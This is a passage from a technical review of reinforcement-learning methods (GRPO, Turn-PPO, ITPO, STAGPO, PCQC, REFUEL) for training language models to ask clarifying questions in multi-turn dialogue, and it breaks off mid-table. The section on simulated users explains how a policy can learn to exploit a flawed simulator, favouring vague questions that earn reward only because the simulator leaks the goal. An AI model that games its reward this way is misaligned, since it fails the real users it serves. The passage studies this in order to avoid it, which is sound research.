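Here $\rho_{i,\ell}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the optimiser makes several updates on the same batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. This limits how far a few samples can move the policy.

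The last term penalises distance from the reference model. For each token,

$$d_{i,\ell} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, for example, $d$ is 0.19. PPO usually subtracts its penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it straight into the objective, so the advantages depend on the task reward alone.

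Shao and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per question, each a single reply, and set $\beta = 0.04$. They made one update after each round of sampling, so every ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect. Their seven-billion-parameter model reached 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Two later papers, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025), omit the penalty for diverging from the reference model. *AgentMath* does so to encourage exploration, and it also raises the upper clipping limit because a relative limit leaves rare tokens little room to increase. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60% in one round, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. A model that rarely asks questions initially assigns low probability to many of the words it needs to ask them.

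### Four conversations as one group

For multi-turn tasks, each attempt is a whole trajectory. The customer's words stay in the context, but the objective excludes ("masks") them, as the summed DPO loss does. Every token the policy wrote, from its first question to its final answer, gets the same advantage.

The table shows the four jacket conversations as a group. A asked twice, B and C asked once and then guessed, and D answered immediately. The two columns on the right show what happens if C's guess is lucky too.

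| Conversation | Reward | Advantage | Reward if C is lucky | Advantage if C is lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| C | −1.1 | −1.05 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.95 | −1.0 | −1.73 |

In the original group, the mean is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.951. Conversations A, B and C open with the question about the rail, and their advantages add up to 0.95. D's immediate answer gets −0.95, so the update makes asking first more probable. After the customer's reply, A's second question gets 0.95, while the guesses in B and C get 1.05 and −1.05, which cancel, so the update also makes asking again more probable.

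With a second lucky guess, the mean rises to 0.4 and the standard deviation falls to 0.809. Asking first still does well, but after the first question, the two guesses each get an advantage of 0.62 and the second question gets 0.49. If the policy had been asking and guessing about equally often at that point, the update would move it towards guessing, even though the assistant's plan is the same in both groups and only its luck differs.

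Luck averages out over many groups. If A and D stay the same, the two guesses are both right a quarter of the time, both wrong a quarter of the time and split half the time. Across these cases, the average advantage is 1.03 for A, zero for the guesses and −1.03 for D, which is the right order. A large group does some of this averaging within a single update.

Like DPO on whole conversations, GRPO penalises good messages in bad conversations. C's first question, for example, gets the same advantage of −1.05 as its wrong guess. In *STEP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) manually compared 100 failed trajectories with successful ones from agents that operate a computer through its screen. Of the failures, 78 contained a run of steps identical to one in a success, and about 39% of the individual steps in the failures were valid. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the successful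 trajectories that contain the same steps reinforce them. In the jacket group, A and B reinforce the question about the rail by more than C penalises it. The shared advantage is therefore more noisy than wrong, and the noise means that training needs more conversations.

### Gaps, ties and scale

A GRPO group keeps the size of the gaps between rewards, which a preference pair loses. B's advantage is 0.11 above A's and 2.10 above C's, so saving one question by luck has a twentieth of the effect of a wrong answer. Subtracting the group's mean from a reward compares it with every member's reward at once. A's reward is 0.9 above the mean, and this 0.9 is the average of A's gaps to the four members (0 to itself, −0.1 to B, 1.9 to C and 1.8 to D).

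If every reward in a group is the same, the policy learns nothing from the task. Four copies of A all receive 0.8, so each reward's difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* add a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and only the penalty for moving away from the reference model, if there is one, still affects the policy.

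This is harmless when the policy has mastered the task, but the same thing happens when it always fails. A policy that always names one of the four jackets at random will be wrong in all four conversations in 32% of its groups. Most of its other groups have unequal rewards, but the policy learns from them only which jacket to name, since no conversation in them contains a question. If the policy asks a question in 5% of conversations, a group of four has a 19% chance of including one, while a group of 64 has a 96% chance. The risk of sampling no questions is one reason to start with SFT.

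Dividing by the standard deviation discards the absolute scale of the rewards, so GRPO preserves the relative sizes of reward gaps within a group but not between groups. In a group of two conversations like A and two like B, the rewards differ by 0.1, and the advantages are −1 for A and 1 for B. In a group of two like B and two like C, the rewards differ by 2.0, but the advantages are again 1 and −1.

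For clarifying questions, this can train a policy to ask less often even when asking raises the average reward. Suppose a policy doesn't yet distinguish requests with one jacket in view from requests with two, and asks in two of its four attempts at each. With one jacket, answering earns 1 and asking first earns 0.9, so each question gets an advantage of −1. With two jackets, asking first earns 0.9 and guessing earns 1 or −1, so each question gets an advantage of 0.27 when averaged over the possible outcomes of the guesses. The pressure against needless questions is almost four times as strong as the pressure towards useful ones, even though a needless question lowers the reward by only 0.1 and a useful one raises it by 0.9 on average.

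Larger groups reduce the imbalance to a little under two to one, but it is still in the wrong direction. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.05 and 0.45, which matches the rewards. A policy that learns to distinguish the two kinds of request can escape the problem by raising one probability and lowering the other, but training may push it strongly towards silence before it learns the distinction.

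### Predicting what each turn is worth

*DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of a solution. The method normalises these scores across all the steps in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This requires a way to score individual steps, which is the hard part in a conversation.

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) returns to a learned critic, but one that makes one prediction per turn instead of one per token. Before each message the policy writes, the critic reads the conversation so far and predicts the final reward. In the simplest version, a message's advantage is the next turn's prediction minus the current one. For the last message, it is the actual reward minus the last prediction.

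Suppose the jacket policy asks half the time and guesses half the time at the start, does the same after one question, and answers correctly after two. Its expected reward is −0.075 at the start, 0.35 after one question and 0.8 after two. A perfect critic would give these advantages:

| Conversation | GRPO, every message | Critic, first message | Critic, second message | Critic, third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
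| A | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.425 | 0.55 | none |
| C | −1.05 | 0.425 | −1.45 | none |
| D | −0.95 | −0.925 | none | none |

The first question gets the same credit in A, B and C, whatever happened afterwards. Luck still affects the credit for guesses, but that credit averages −0.45, while A's second question gets 0.45. A real critic has to learn these values from sampled conversations, and its errors directly affect the advantages.

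Li and colleagues compared the methods on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives average rewards, which the two tasks measure on different scales. "Crash" means training failed.

| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO, one prediction per token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
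| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO finished training, Turn-PPO scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher, and the published scores don't include a measure of variation between runs. Part of that gap may come from the data, because each batch of 256 trajectories on WebShop covered 16 tasks for GRPO but 256 for PPO, which needs only one attempt per task. Turn-PPO's stability is more impressive, particularly on Sokoban, where both methods used 16 attempts per task.

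GRPO's crashes were hard to prevent. On WebShop with the reasoning model, Li and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, then the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and then tried more tasks with fewer attempts at each. The first two changes made almost no difference, and the third delayed the crash. They blame the shared advantage and noisy estimates from a few samples. But ordinary PPO, which predicts a value for every token, also avoided the crashes, so either a per-token or a per-turn critic seems to be enough for stability. Crediting whole turns brings a further improvement that is clear only on Sokoban.

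Turn-PPO uses a critic, the second network that GRPO was designed to avoid. The critic needs a learning rate five to ten times the policy's, and small changes to either rate could make training fail. Neither test task includes a person who answers questions, so the results do not show how well a critic works when a customer's replies are hard to predict.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, use a second model in another way. Their method, ITPO, borrows the implicit reward from DPO. A scoring model $\pi_\phi$ starts as a copy of the policy, and the score of turn $k$ is the sum of its log ratios over the tokens of that turn:

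$$S_k = \sum_{\ell \in \text{turn } k} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(w_\ell \mid \text{context})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_\ell \mid \text{context})}.$$

Nobody labels the turns. The scoring model learns only from how each conversation ended. Writing $S$ for the total over all turns and $R$ for a final reward between 0 and 1, its loss is

$$-R \log \sigma(S) - (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(S)\big).$$

If successful conversations tend to open with a question about the rail, the scoring model can lower this loss by giving that question a higher score. Because this credit is based on correlation across many conversations, it can be separated from luck in how any one of them ended.

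The scale of these scores drifts during training, so a second version, Norm-ITPO, turns them into shares of the actual reward $R$. Turn $k$ receives $R\, e^{S_k/\eta} / \sum_j e^{S_j/\eta}$, where $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are. With $\eta = 1$, turn scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. GRPO then normalises the rewards separately for each turn number, so it compares second turns with other second turns. This comparison is rough because, by the second turn, one conversation may still be narrowing down the request while another is already finishing.

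Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a simulated user on three tasks. As a tutor, the model has to draw out the missing details of a mathematics problem. As a writing assistant, it has to match a document the user has in mind, and BLEU measures the overlap. As a doctor, it has to find the diagnosis. All the trained models below used GRPO and differ in how the reward was divided among turns.

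| Credit | Tutoring, accuracy | Writing, BLEU | Medicine, diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.81 | 24.97 | 25.52 |
| One reward for every turn | 26.37 | 39.33 | 66.41 |
| Random shares | 26.62 | 38.47 | 61.95 |
| Shares chosen by another language model | 30.62 | 42.47 | 63.12 |
| ITPO | 26.37 | 44.60 | 67.61 |
| Norm-ITPO | 31.12 | 42.78 | 71.74 |

Norm-ITPO beat the shared reward on all three tasks, by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Random shares did not help, so splitting the reward does not by itself explain the gain. On tutoring, though, a language model that read the conversation and chose the shares did almost as well as Norm-ITPO, and plain ITPO matched the shared reward exactly. The table has no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

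The turn scores also agree fairly well with human judgement. Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. ITPO matched 47 of the 64 choices and Norm-ITPO matched 48, compared with 16 expected by chance and 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. ITPO needs no labelled turns, but it needs a second language model trained alongside the policy, and enough varied outcomes for that model to learn from.

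### Comparing turns in the same situation

A group can also provide a baseline for a single turn if several of its conversations reach the same point. In the jacket group, A, B and C all reach a history that specifies the rail but not the jacket. Their average reward is 0.2. Relative to that baseline, A's second question is worth 0.6, while the guesses in B and C are worth 0.7 and −1.3, or −0.3 on average. D never reaches this point, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

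With real users, two conversations rarely have identical histories. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with state-grouped policy optimisation (STAGPO). Before each message, the agent writes a short hidden note of what the task needs, what information is missing and how it has tried to get it. A fixed rule reduces the note to a key. For a restaurant booking, the key records that the agent knows the area, food and party size but omits their values, so bookings for two and for six can share a key.

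STAGPO groups turns that have the same key if they come from at least three of the eight conversations sampled for a task. It subtracts the group's average from each turn's eventual reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation for the whole task, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Using the task's standard deviation avoids part of the scale problem, since dividing by the group's own would always give 1 and −1 for a group of two turns, however small the difference between their rewards. The eventual reward shrinks by 5% for each further turn, which favours finishing sooner.

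Bao and colleagues work through an example in which the day of a booking is missing. In two conversations the model asks for the day and succeeds, and in a third it books without asking and fails. Half of the eight conversations succeed, so plain GRPO gives every turn an advantage of 1 or −1. The extra term lowers the advantage of the premature booking to −2.09 and raises the average advantage of the two questions to about 1.5.

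They tested the method with "weak" users. A simulated customer replies as usual, but each sentence has a 40% chance of reaching the agent only as a marker for inaudible speech. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, a two-billion-parameter model trained with STAGPO completed 76.8% of tasks, and one trained with GRPO completed 72.0%. The two models started from different places, however. STAGPO began with supervised fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own successful conversations, and GRPO began from the base model. Further runs show how much this matters:

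| Starting point | GRPO | STAGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.0% | 67.1% |
| Fine-tuned on 33 conversations | 62.5% | 76.8% |

STAGPO led by 14.3 points when training began from the fine-tuned model but trailed by 4.9 when it began from the base model. Bao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning narrows what the model tries, and that GRPO then reinforces repeated tool calls, while STAGPO can rank a repetitive turn below one that makes progress. The fine-tuned model also writes more consistent notes. The share of turns with a usable group rose from 30% to 48% during its training but fell from 24% to 19% during the base model's.

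The gain comes from comparing turns, because GRPO with the same notes but no grouping reached only 60.1%. A note can be wrong and still be useful, as long as the agent makes the same mistake in comparable situations. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to a second benchmark, the retail tasks of τ²-bench. STAGPO scored 40.6% there and GRPO scored 24.0% from the base model, but the gap shrinks to one point when both methods start from the fine-tuned model, where GRPO scored 39.6%.

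Bao and colleagues also show why a policy needs to learn which question to ask and when. A prompt that made agents ask five times as often after an inaudible passage changed their success on ToolWOZ by less than two points. In a separate trial, they restarted conversations at points where the masking seemed to have removed something important. Asking once for the missing part to be repeated recovered 41% of the gain the full reply would have brought, or 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking after every inaudible passage recovered 12%. STAGPO needs no critic, but someone has to design the note and the key for each new kind of task.

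The comparison can be exact if the policy tries several messages from the same history, as segment-level preference training does when it restarts a conversation at a mistake. But playing every alternative through to the end takes a lot of computation. *PCQC* (privileged counterfactual question credit; Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation in medical consultations. "Privileged" refers to the patient's full case file, which is available in training but hidden from the policy, and "counterfactual" refers to questions the doctor could have asked but did not.

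At each turn of a consultation in PCQC, the policy proposes four questions. A simulated patient answers all four from the case file, and a fixed language model estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer. PCQC normalises the four probabilities like rewards in a GRPO group and uses them to credit the words of the questions. The policy learns from all four questions, although only one question and its answer become part of the consultation.

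In the four-jacket case, suppose two of the proposed questions would halve the set and two would reveal nothing. The probability of naming the right jacket is 0.5 after the useful questions and 0.25 after the others, so the useful questions receive a credit of 0.87 and the others −0.87. The scale problem also occurs here. Probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 would produce the same credits, since PCQC sets credits to zero only when the standard deviation is below 0.0001.

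PCQC adds this credit to ordinary GRPO on the final diagnosis. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method and report averages:

| Test set | GRPO, accuracy | PCQC, accuracy | GRPO, questions | PCQC, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.3% | 62.5% | 2.28 | 1.51 |
| MedicalExam | 61.6% | 61.8% | 2.36 | 1.55 |
| MedMCQA | 49.2% | 54.5% | 2.14 | 1.56 |
| iCRAFT-MD | 67.9% | 73.6% | 2.23 | 1.41 |
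| Average | 58.7% | 63.1% | 2.25 | 1.51 |

PCQC was more accurate than GRPO on average and asked a third fewer questions. The fine-tuned model that both methods started from scored 49.5% with 1.46 questions, so GRPO improved diagnosis partly by asking more, while PCQC improved it further with almost no extra questions. Total computing time was similar because GRPO sampled 32 full consultations per case and PCQC sampled only four.

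The accuracy gain is less certain than it appears from the averages. When Li and colleagues compared one trained model of each kind case by case, the difference was statistically clear only on MedQA, at 5.5 points. They had also used MedQA to develop the method and choose which versions of the models to test. On MedicalExam, the averages over three runs are almost identical.

Controls with four consultations per case help show where the improvement comes from. On the three test sets other than iCRAFT-MD, accuracy was 49.4% when only the diagnosis was rewarded, 54.2% when the questions actually asked also received credit, and 59.6% with full PCQC. In another control, PCQC computed its credit from all four questions but applied it only to the one the doctor asked. Accuracy on the four test sets then averaged 60.0%, with 2.15 questions asked, compared with 63.0% and 1.57 questions for the matching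 PCQC run. Learning from the unasked questions, beyond using them to compute credit, therefore seems to help, though each control was run only once.

The method needs a complete case file, a known correct answer, a simulated patient and a model that can judge a partial consultation. A medical benchmark has all of these, but few ordinary requests do. The method assigns credit by ranking questions against one another, which gives no direct signal about when to stop asking. That still depends on the reward for the diagnosis. Because the scoring model scores the consultation after only one more answer, it would undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second one. To check how much this matters, Li and colleagues took the openings of 128 MedQA cases and, for each of the four proposed questions, continued the consultation to a diagnosis eight times. Consultations that began with the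 top-scoring question ended in a correct diagnosis 65.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for a question chosen at random.

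## Recorded conversations and simulated users

The group-relative methods described so far train on attempts produced by the current policy, while most of the preference-based methods train on pairs collected beforehand. When DPO and GRPO are compared, they therefore often differ in both the form of the training signal and the source of the conversations, and either difference could explain a better score.

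Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, classify training methods first by the source of their trajectories, and treat whether those trajectories come with preferences or rewards as secondary. Off-policy learning uses trajectories from anywhere except the current policy, such as a human expert, another model or an earlier version of the policy. On-policy learning uses trajectories that the current policy has just generated.

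The two choices can be combined in four ways. Examples of the less familiar combinations are ACT, a preference method that samples new replies while teaching a model when to ask clarifying questions, and Swift, which standardises rewards over logged trajectories.

| | Recorded conversations | Newly sampled conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Standard DPO on a fixed set of pairs | Online DPO, which keeps sampling and labelling new pairs; ACT |
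| Group or standardised scores | Swift | GRPO with live rollouts |

Segment-level preference training (SDPO) belongs with the methods that use recorded conversations. The model generated its own preference pairs, but it did so before training began, and the policy's outputs become less like those pairs as training proceeds. MTPO belongs with the methods that use simulated users because it samples new conversations throughout training.

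A single training example can also mix the two sources. A developer can take the first three turns from a log and generate the fourth with the current policy, so it helps to consider the sources of the history and the reply separately.

### Why recorded histories can mislead

Suppose a shop trains a model on transcripts in which experienced staff always ask "Left rail or right rail?" and customers answer "Left." The model learns what to do after a clear question and a clear reply. In use, it sometimes asks "Which one?" and the customer says "The blue one," although several jackets are blue. None of the transcripts continues from there, so the model has had no practice at recovering. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this mismatch covariate shift, meaning that the conversation histories in training come from a different policy than those in use.

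Logs also contain replies only to the original assistant's questions, so if the policy asks a new question after a recorded history, the log has no reply to it. A developer can score the new question on its own, but that score ignores later turns, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues identified. The developer can also continue with the recorded customer's next message, as Gao and colleagues do in one of their experiments, where the user's messages come from a dataset in a fixed order. The wording is human, but the message may not answer the policy's question. For example, a customer who has just been asked "Which rail?" might reply "Do you have it in green?"

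### REFUEL: pairs from the policy's own conversations

Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL (regressing the relative future) to learn from pairs without using recorded histories. In each round, the current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. The policy then writes two different replies to the same history $h$ and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

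Call the two replies $r$ and $r'$, their final rewards $R$ and $R'$, and the policy that produced them $\pi_k$. The new policy minimises the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid h)}{\pi_k(r\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r'\mid h)}{\pi_k(r'\mid h)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. As in DPO, the normalising term cancels, but REFUEL fits the size of the gap in reward instead of a label.

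In the jacket game, after the question about the rail, asking again beats guessing by 1.9 half the time and loses by 0.1 the other half. Labels that record only the winner would split evenly, so DPO would learn no preference. REFUEL minimizes squared error, so it would learn the average gap, 0.9. With $\eta = 1$, a policy that asked again half the time would then do so 71% of the time.

That change also raises the value of the first question from 0.35, when the policy asked again half the time, to 0.54. REFUEL can account for this increase in the next round because it samples new conversations from the updated policy.

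REFUEL in effect uses a group of two attempts that share a history. It needs no critic, since each attempt serves as the baseline for the other, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table lists it with the pairwise methods.

Gao and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds, at least one of the policies produced along the way falls short of any comparison policy by at most the order of

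$$H\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}}+H\sqrt{C_h\,C_r\,\xi}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of turns and $\xi$ is the average squared error in fitting the gaps. $C_h$ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy reaches a history and how often the training policies do, and $C_r$ is the same ratio for replies. If the policy asks a question 1% of the time in a situation where the comparison policy always asks, $C_r$ is at least 100, which multiplies the second term by at least ten. If it never asks, there is no guarantee. New conversations solve the problem of unfamiliar histories, but a policy still cannot learn from questions it never asks. The proof also assumes that training starts from a policy that chooses at random, and a language model does not.

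### The same loss on different conversations

The experiments in "Regressing the Relative Future" keep the DPO loss fixed while changing the data. All runs started from Llama-3-8B-it. Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user for up to five turns, and GPT-4 compared each trained model with the starting model on 500 test conversations. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Loss | History | Replies | Turns trained | Average win rate | Win rate at turn 5 |
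|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Recorded | Recorded | Last | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| DPO | Recorded | New | Last | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| DPO | Recorded | New, continued to the end | Any | 52.7% | 49.2% |
| DPO | New | New | Last | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| REFUEL | New | New, continued to the end | Any | 56.6% | 58.6% |

DPO on fully recorded data made the model slightly worse. Sampling new replies added 5.9 points to the average, and sampling new histories as well added another 2.0. At the fifth turn, where a model's own earlier messages should matter most, new histories added 3.6 points.

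With 500 conversations, the margin of error on a single turn's win rate is about 4.4 points, so the benefit of new histories is uncertain from the DPO results alone. But the same change also raised the average win rate with two other losses. The average rose from 51.5% to 54.2% for REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends, and from 44.3% to 48.0% for RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

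The loss also affected the results. On new histories and new replies, RLOO scored 48.0% and DPO scored 53.7%, so the source of the conversations cannot explain every difference between methods. This comparison provides little evidence about GRPO, which normally uses larger groups than the two replies available here.

REFUEL's lead over the best DPO run comes from several changes at once, since it also trains on every turn and fits the size of the reward gap. The trained 8B model did better than Llama-3.1-70B-it at the fourth and fifth turns (57.2% against 53.0%, and 58.6% against 55.4%), though the larger model did better over the whole conversation. The same simulator played the user in training and testing.

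### How differences can build up over turns

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026) bounds the error that recorded histories can introduce. It compares the trained policy $\pi$ with the policy $\pi'$ that produced the recordings.

Turns run from 0 to $H-1$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the distance between the two policies' message distributions at turn $t$, averaged over the recorded histories. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies with no messages in common. If $\pi$ moves 10% of its probability to other messages, $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.2. Let $\Delta_t$ be the same distance between the two policies' distributions over the histories they reach by turn $t$.

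Both policies start from the same requests, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. After that,

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The histories at the next turn can differ because they already differed or because the policies now choose different messages. The user adds nothing to the distance because the same user responds to both policies.

If the reward at each turn lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the expected rewards at turn $t$ can differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t)$. Write $J$ for the expected total reward. Adding up the turns gives

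$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi')| \le R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

A difference at one turn counts once for that turn and once for each later turn, because it can affect them too, so a difference at the first of seven turns counts seven times. If the difference is a constant $e$ at every turn, the sum over $H$ turns is $eH(H+1)/2$. The bound is this sum times the maximum reward, and the sum grows from $3e$ at two turns to $28e$ at seven.

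This is an upper limit, so the actual difference may be smaller. The total reward over seven turns cannot differ by more than $14R_{\max}$, so the bound gives no information once $e$ reaches 0.5. A real conversation can also recover, since an assistant that asks a vague question and gets a vague reply can ask a better question next.

The bound also doesn't distinguish better policies from worse ones. Training is supposed to make the policy differ from the one in the logs, and an improvement widens the gap as much as a mistake does. The theorem shows only that the two policies' results could be far apart, which doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the shift "severely degrades dialogue quality." Experiments are needed to determine whether recorded histories do harm.

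The quadratic growth also depends on having a reward at every turn. When the only reward comes at the end, the same derivation gives a limit of $He$, which is $2e$ at two turns and $7e$ at seven. The experiments in "From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL" use only a final reward, so the argument for quadratic growth does not apply to them.

### Live training against a recorded baseline

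Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT to help a user edit a document, scored by BLEU, and to work through a hard mathematics problem with a simulated student. Conversations ran for up to seven rounds. In the tests, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, simulated the user and judged the mathematics answers.

Wang and colleagues include two static baselines, and the interpretation of their results depends on which one is compared with the live runs. One is CollabLLM, a preference-based method that they reproduced with offline DPO. The other, Static Context, uses GRPO on histories from fixed logs. Only Static Context has the same form of signal as the live runs.

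| Training | Conversations | User in the training data | Editing, BLEU | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| DPO (CollabLLM) | Recorded | Simulated | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 82.3% ± 1.9 |
| GRPO | Recorded histories | Qwen3-235B | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| GRPO | Live | Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| GRPO | Live | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

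On mathematics, live GRPO training with the prompted user scored 7.0 points higher than CollabLLM, which uses DPO. Wang and colleagues present CollabLLM's result as evidence of a basic limitation of offline training. But GRPO on recorded histories also scored 2.7 points higher than CollabLLM, so the comparison with DPO overstates the effect of live training. Live GRPO scored 4.3 points higher than GRPO on recorded histories, and even that gain is uncertain because accuracy in the live runs had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over three runs.

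On editing, the same change lowered the model's score from 33.8 to 26.1, below the untrained model's 32.2. This contradicts the paper's claim that interactive training consistently beats the static baseline.

The two runs also differed in their simulated users. The recorded histories came from conversations with Qwen3-235B, the same model that played the user in the tests, while the live run used a smaller model with a different manner. The simulator fine-tuned to imitate Qwen3-235B gives a closer comparison. With that simulator, live GRPO beat recorded GRPO by 6.5 points on mathematics but by only 0.8 on editing, which is within the variation between runs. Live training therefore seems to have helped on mathematics, provided that the simulated user resembled the one in the tests.

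### What a simulated user can teach by mistake

Live training usually relies on a simulated user, which takes a lot of computing power to run. In the largest experiment described below, one training run took about 600 GPU-hours and 100,000 simulated conversations. Three quarters of the processors ran the simulated user and two judges, and the rest trained the assistant.

The greater risk is that the simulator behaves unlike a person. Wang and colleagues describe two faults. A simulated user may accept a wrong answer, because its underlying model tends to agree with whatever it reads. It may also reveal the goal too early, because their simulator is given the reference answer, although it is instructed to stay vague at first. They do not report how often either fault occurs.

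In the jacket game, a leak can teach the assistant to ask a vague question that fails with real customers. Suppose the simulated customer responds to "Which one?" by naming the exact jacket. One vague question followed by the right answer earns 0.9, while two careful questions and the right answer earn 0.8, so training favours the vague question. A developer who looked only at the training reward would see an improvement. But real customers reply "The blue one," which doesn't narrow the choice in this shop, and if the assistant then guesses among the four jackets, it earns −0.6 on average.

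When a user accepts a wrong answer, the conversation ends and the policy misses the chance to learn how to correct itself. The acceptance does not raise the reward in either of Wang and colleagues' tasks, because the reward compares the final result with a reference. Where a judge scores the whole conversation, the user's approval might raise the reward directly.

The same paper gives a bound for simulator error. Let $\delta_t$ be the average distance between the real user's and the simulator's choice of reply at turn $t$. For a fixed policy,

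$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\delta_t.$$

The earlier argument also applies with the roles reversed, where the policy is the same in both settings and the user differs. A constant error $\delta$ again gives $3\delta$ at two turns and $28\delta$ at seven.

The restriction to a fixed policy matters because training changes the policy. Training favors messages that get high rewards in simulation, and some may get them only because the simulator handles them badly. A simulator could therefore be accurate for the policy at the start of training and inaccurate for the one at the end.

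Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the simulator on example conversations before using it. With the fine-tuned simulator, the editing score rose from 26.1 to 34.6 and the mathematics score from 89.3% to 91.5%. They describe this as aligning the simulator with real human behaviour, but their appendix shows that the examples came from Qwen3-235B playing the user, and no people took part in the tests. The result shows that it helps to train with a simulated user that resembles the one used in testing, but not that either resembles a person.

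There is better evidence that standard simulators differ from people in ways that matter. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when each of three frontier models played the user. With two small pretrained Qwen models as the user, its success rate was 14.9 and 16.0 points lower than with real users. With simulators trained to play users, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the real-user rate.

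Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator on human conversations and the reasons people gave for what they wrote. They rewarded it for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as hiding a requirement or responding uncooperatively to a clarifying question. Agents that trained with this simulator did better than agents that trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and the advantage held with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This makes it less likely that the agents had only learned one simulator's habits, though all the users in this test were simulated.

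### Changing only the simulator

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports a May 2026 experiment at Berkeley in which Suh, Raj and colleagues trained assistants with different simulated users and tested them with people. They changed only the simulated user, keeping the starting model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct), the GRPO settings and the judges the same.

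Suh and colleagues compared four user simulators, all built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The simplest followed a prompt to play a user with a given goal. The second did the same but began with a real person's first message. The third added a personality with traits such as impatience or careless typing. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT models.

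Suh and colleagues gave the customer the same personality in every attempt within a group, because GRPO compares those attempts with each other. If one attempt had an impatient customer and another had a patient one, the difference in their scores would partly reflect the customers, and GRPO would reward the assistant for getting the patient one.

They also trained one assistant without a simulator, using GRPO on recorded human conversations. The assistant wrote one new reply to each conversation history, and the judges scored only that reply.

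The simulated-user scores in the table range from 0 to 100 and come from the judges used in training. WildBench uses different judges, which check a model's next reply in a real conversation against a list of requirements.

| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | WildBench requirements met | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
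| No training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% | |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing user, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% | Not tested |
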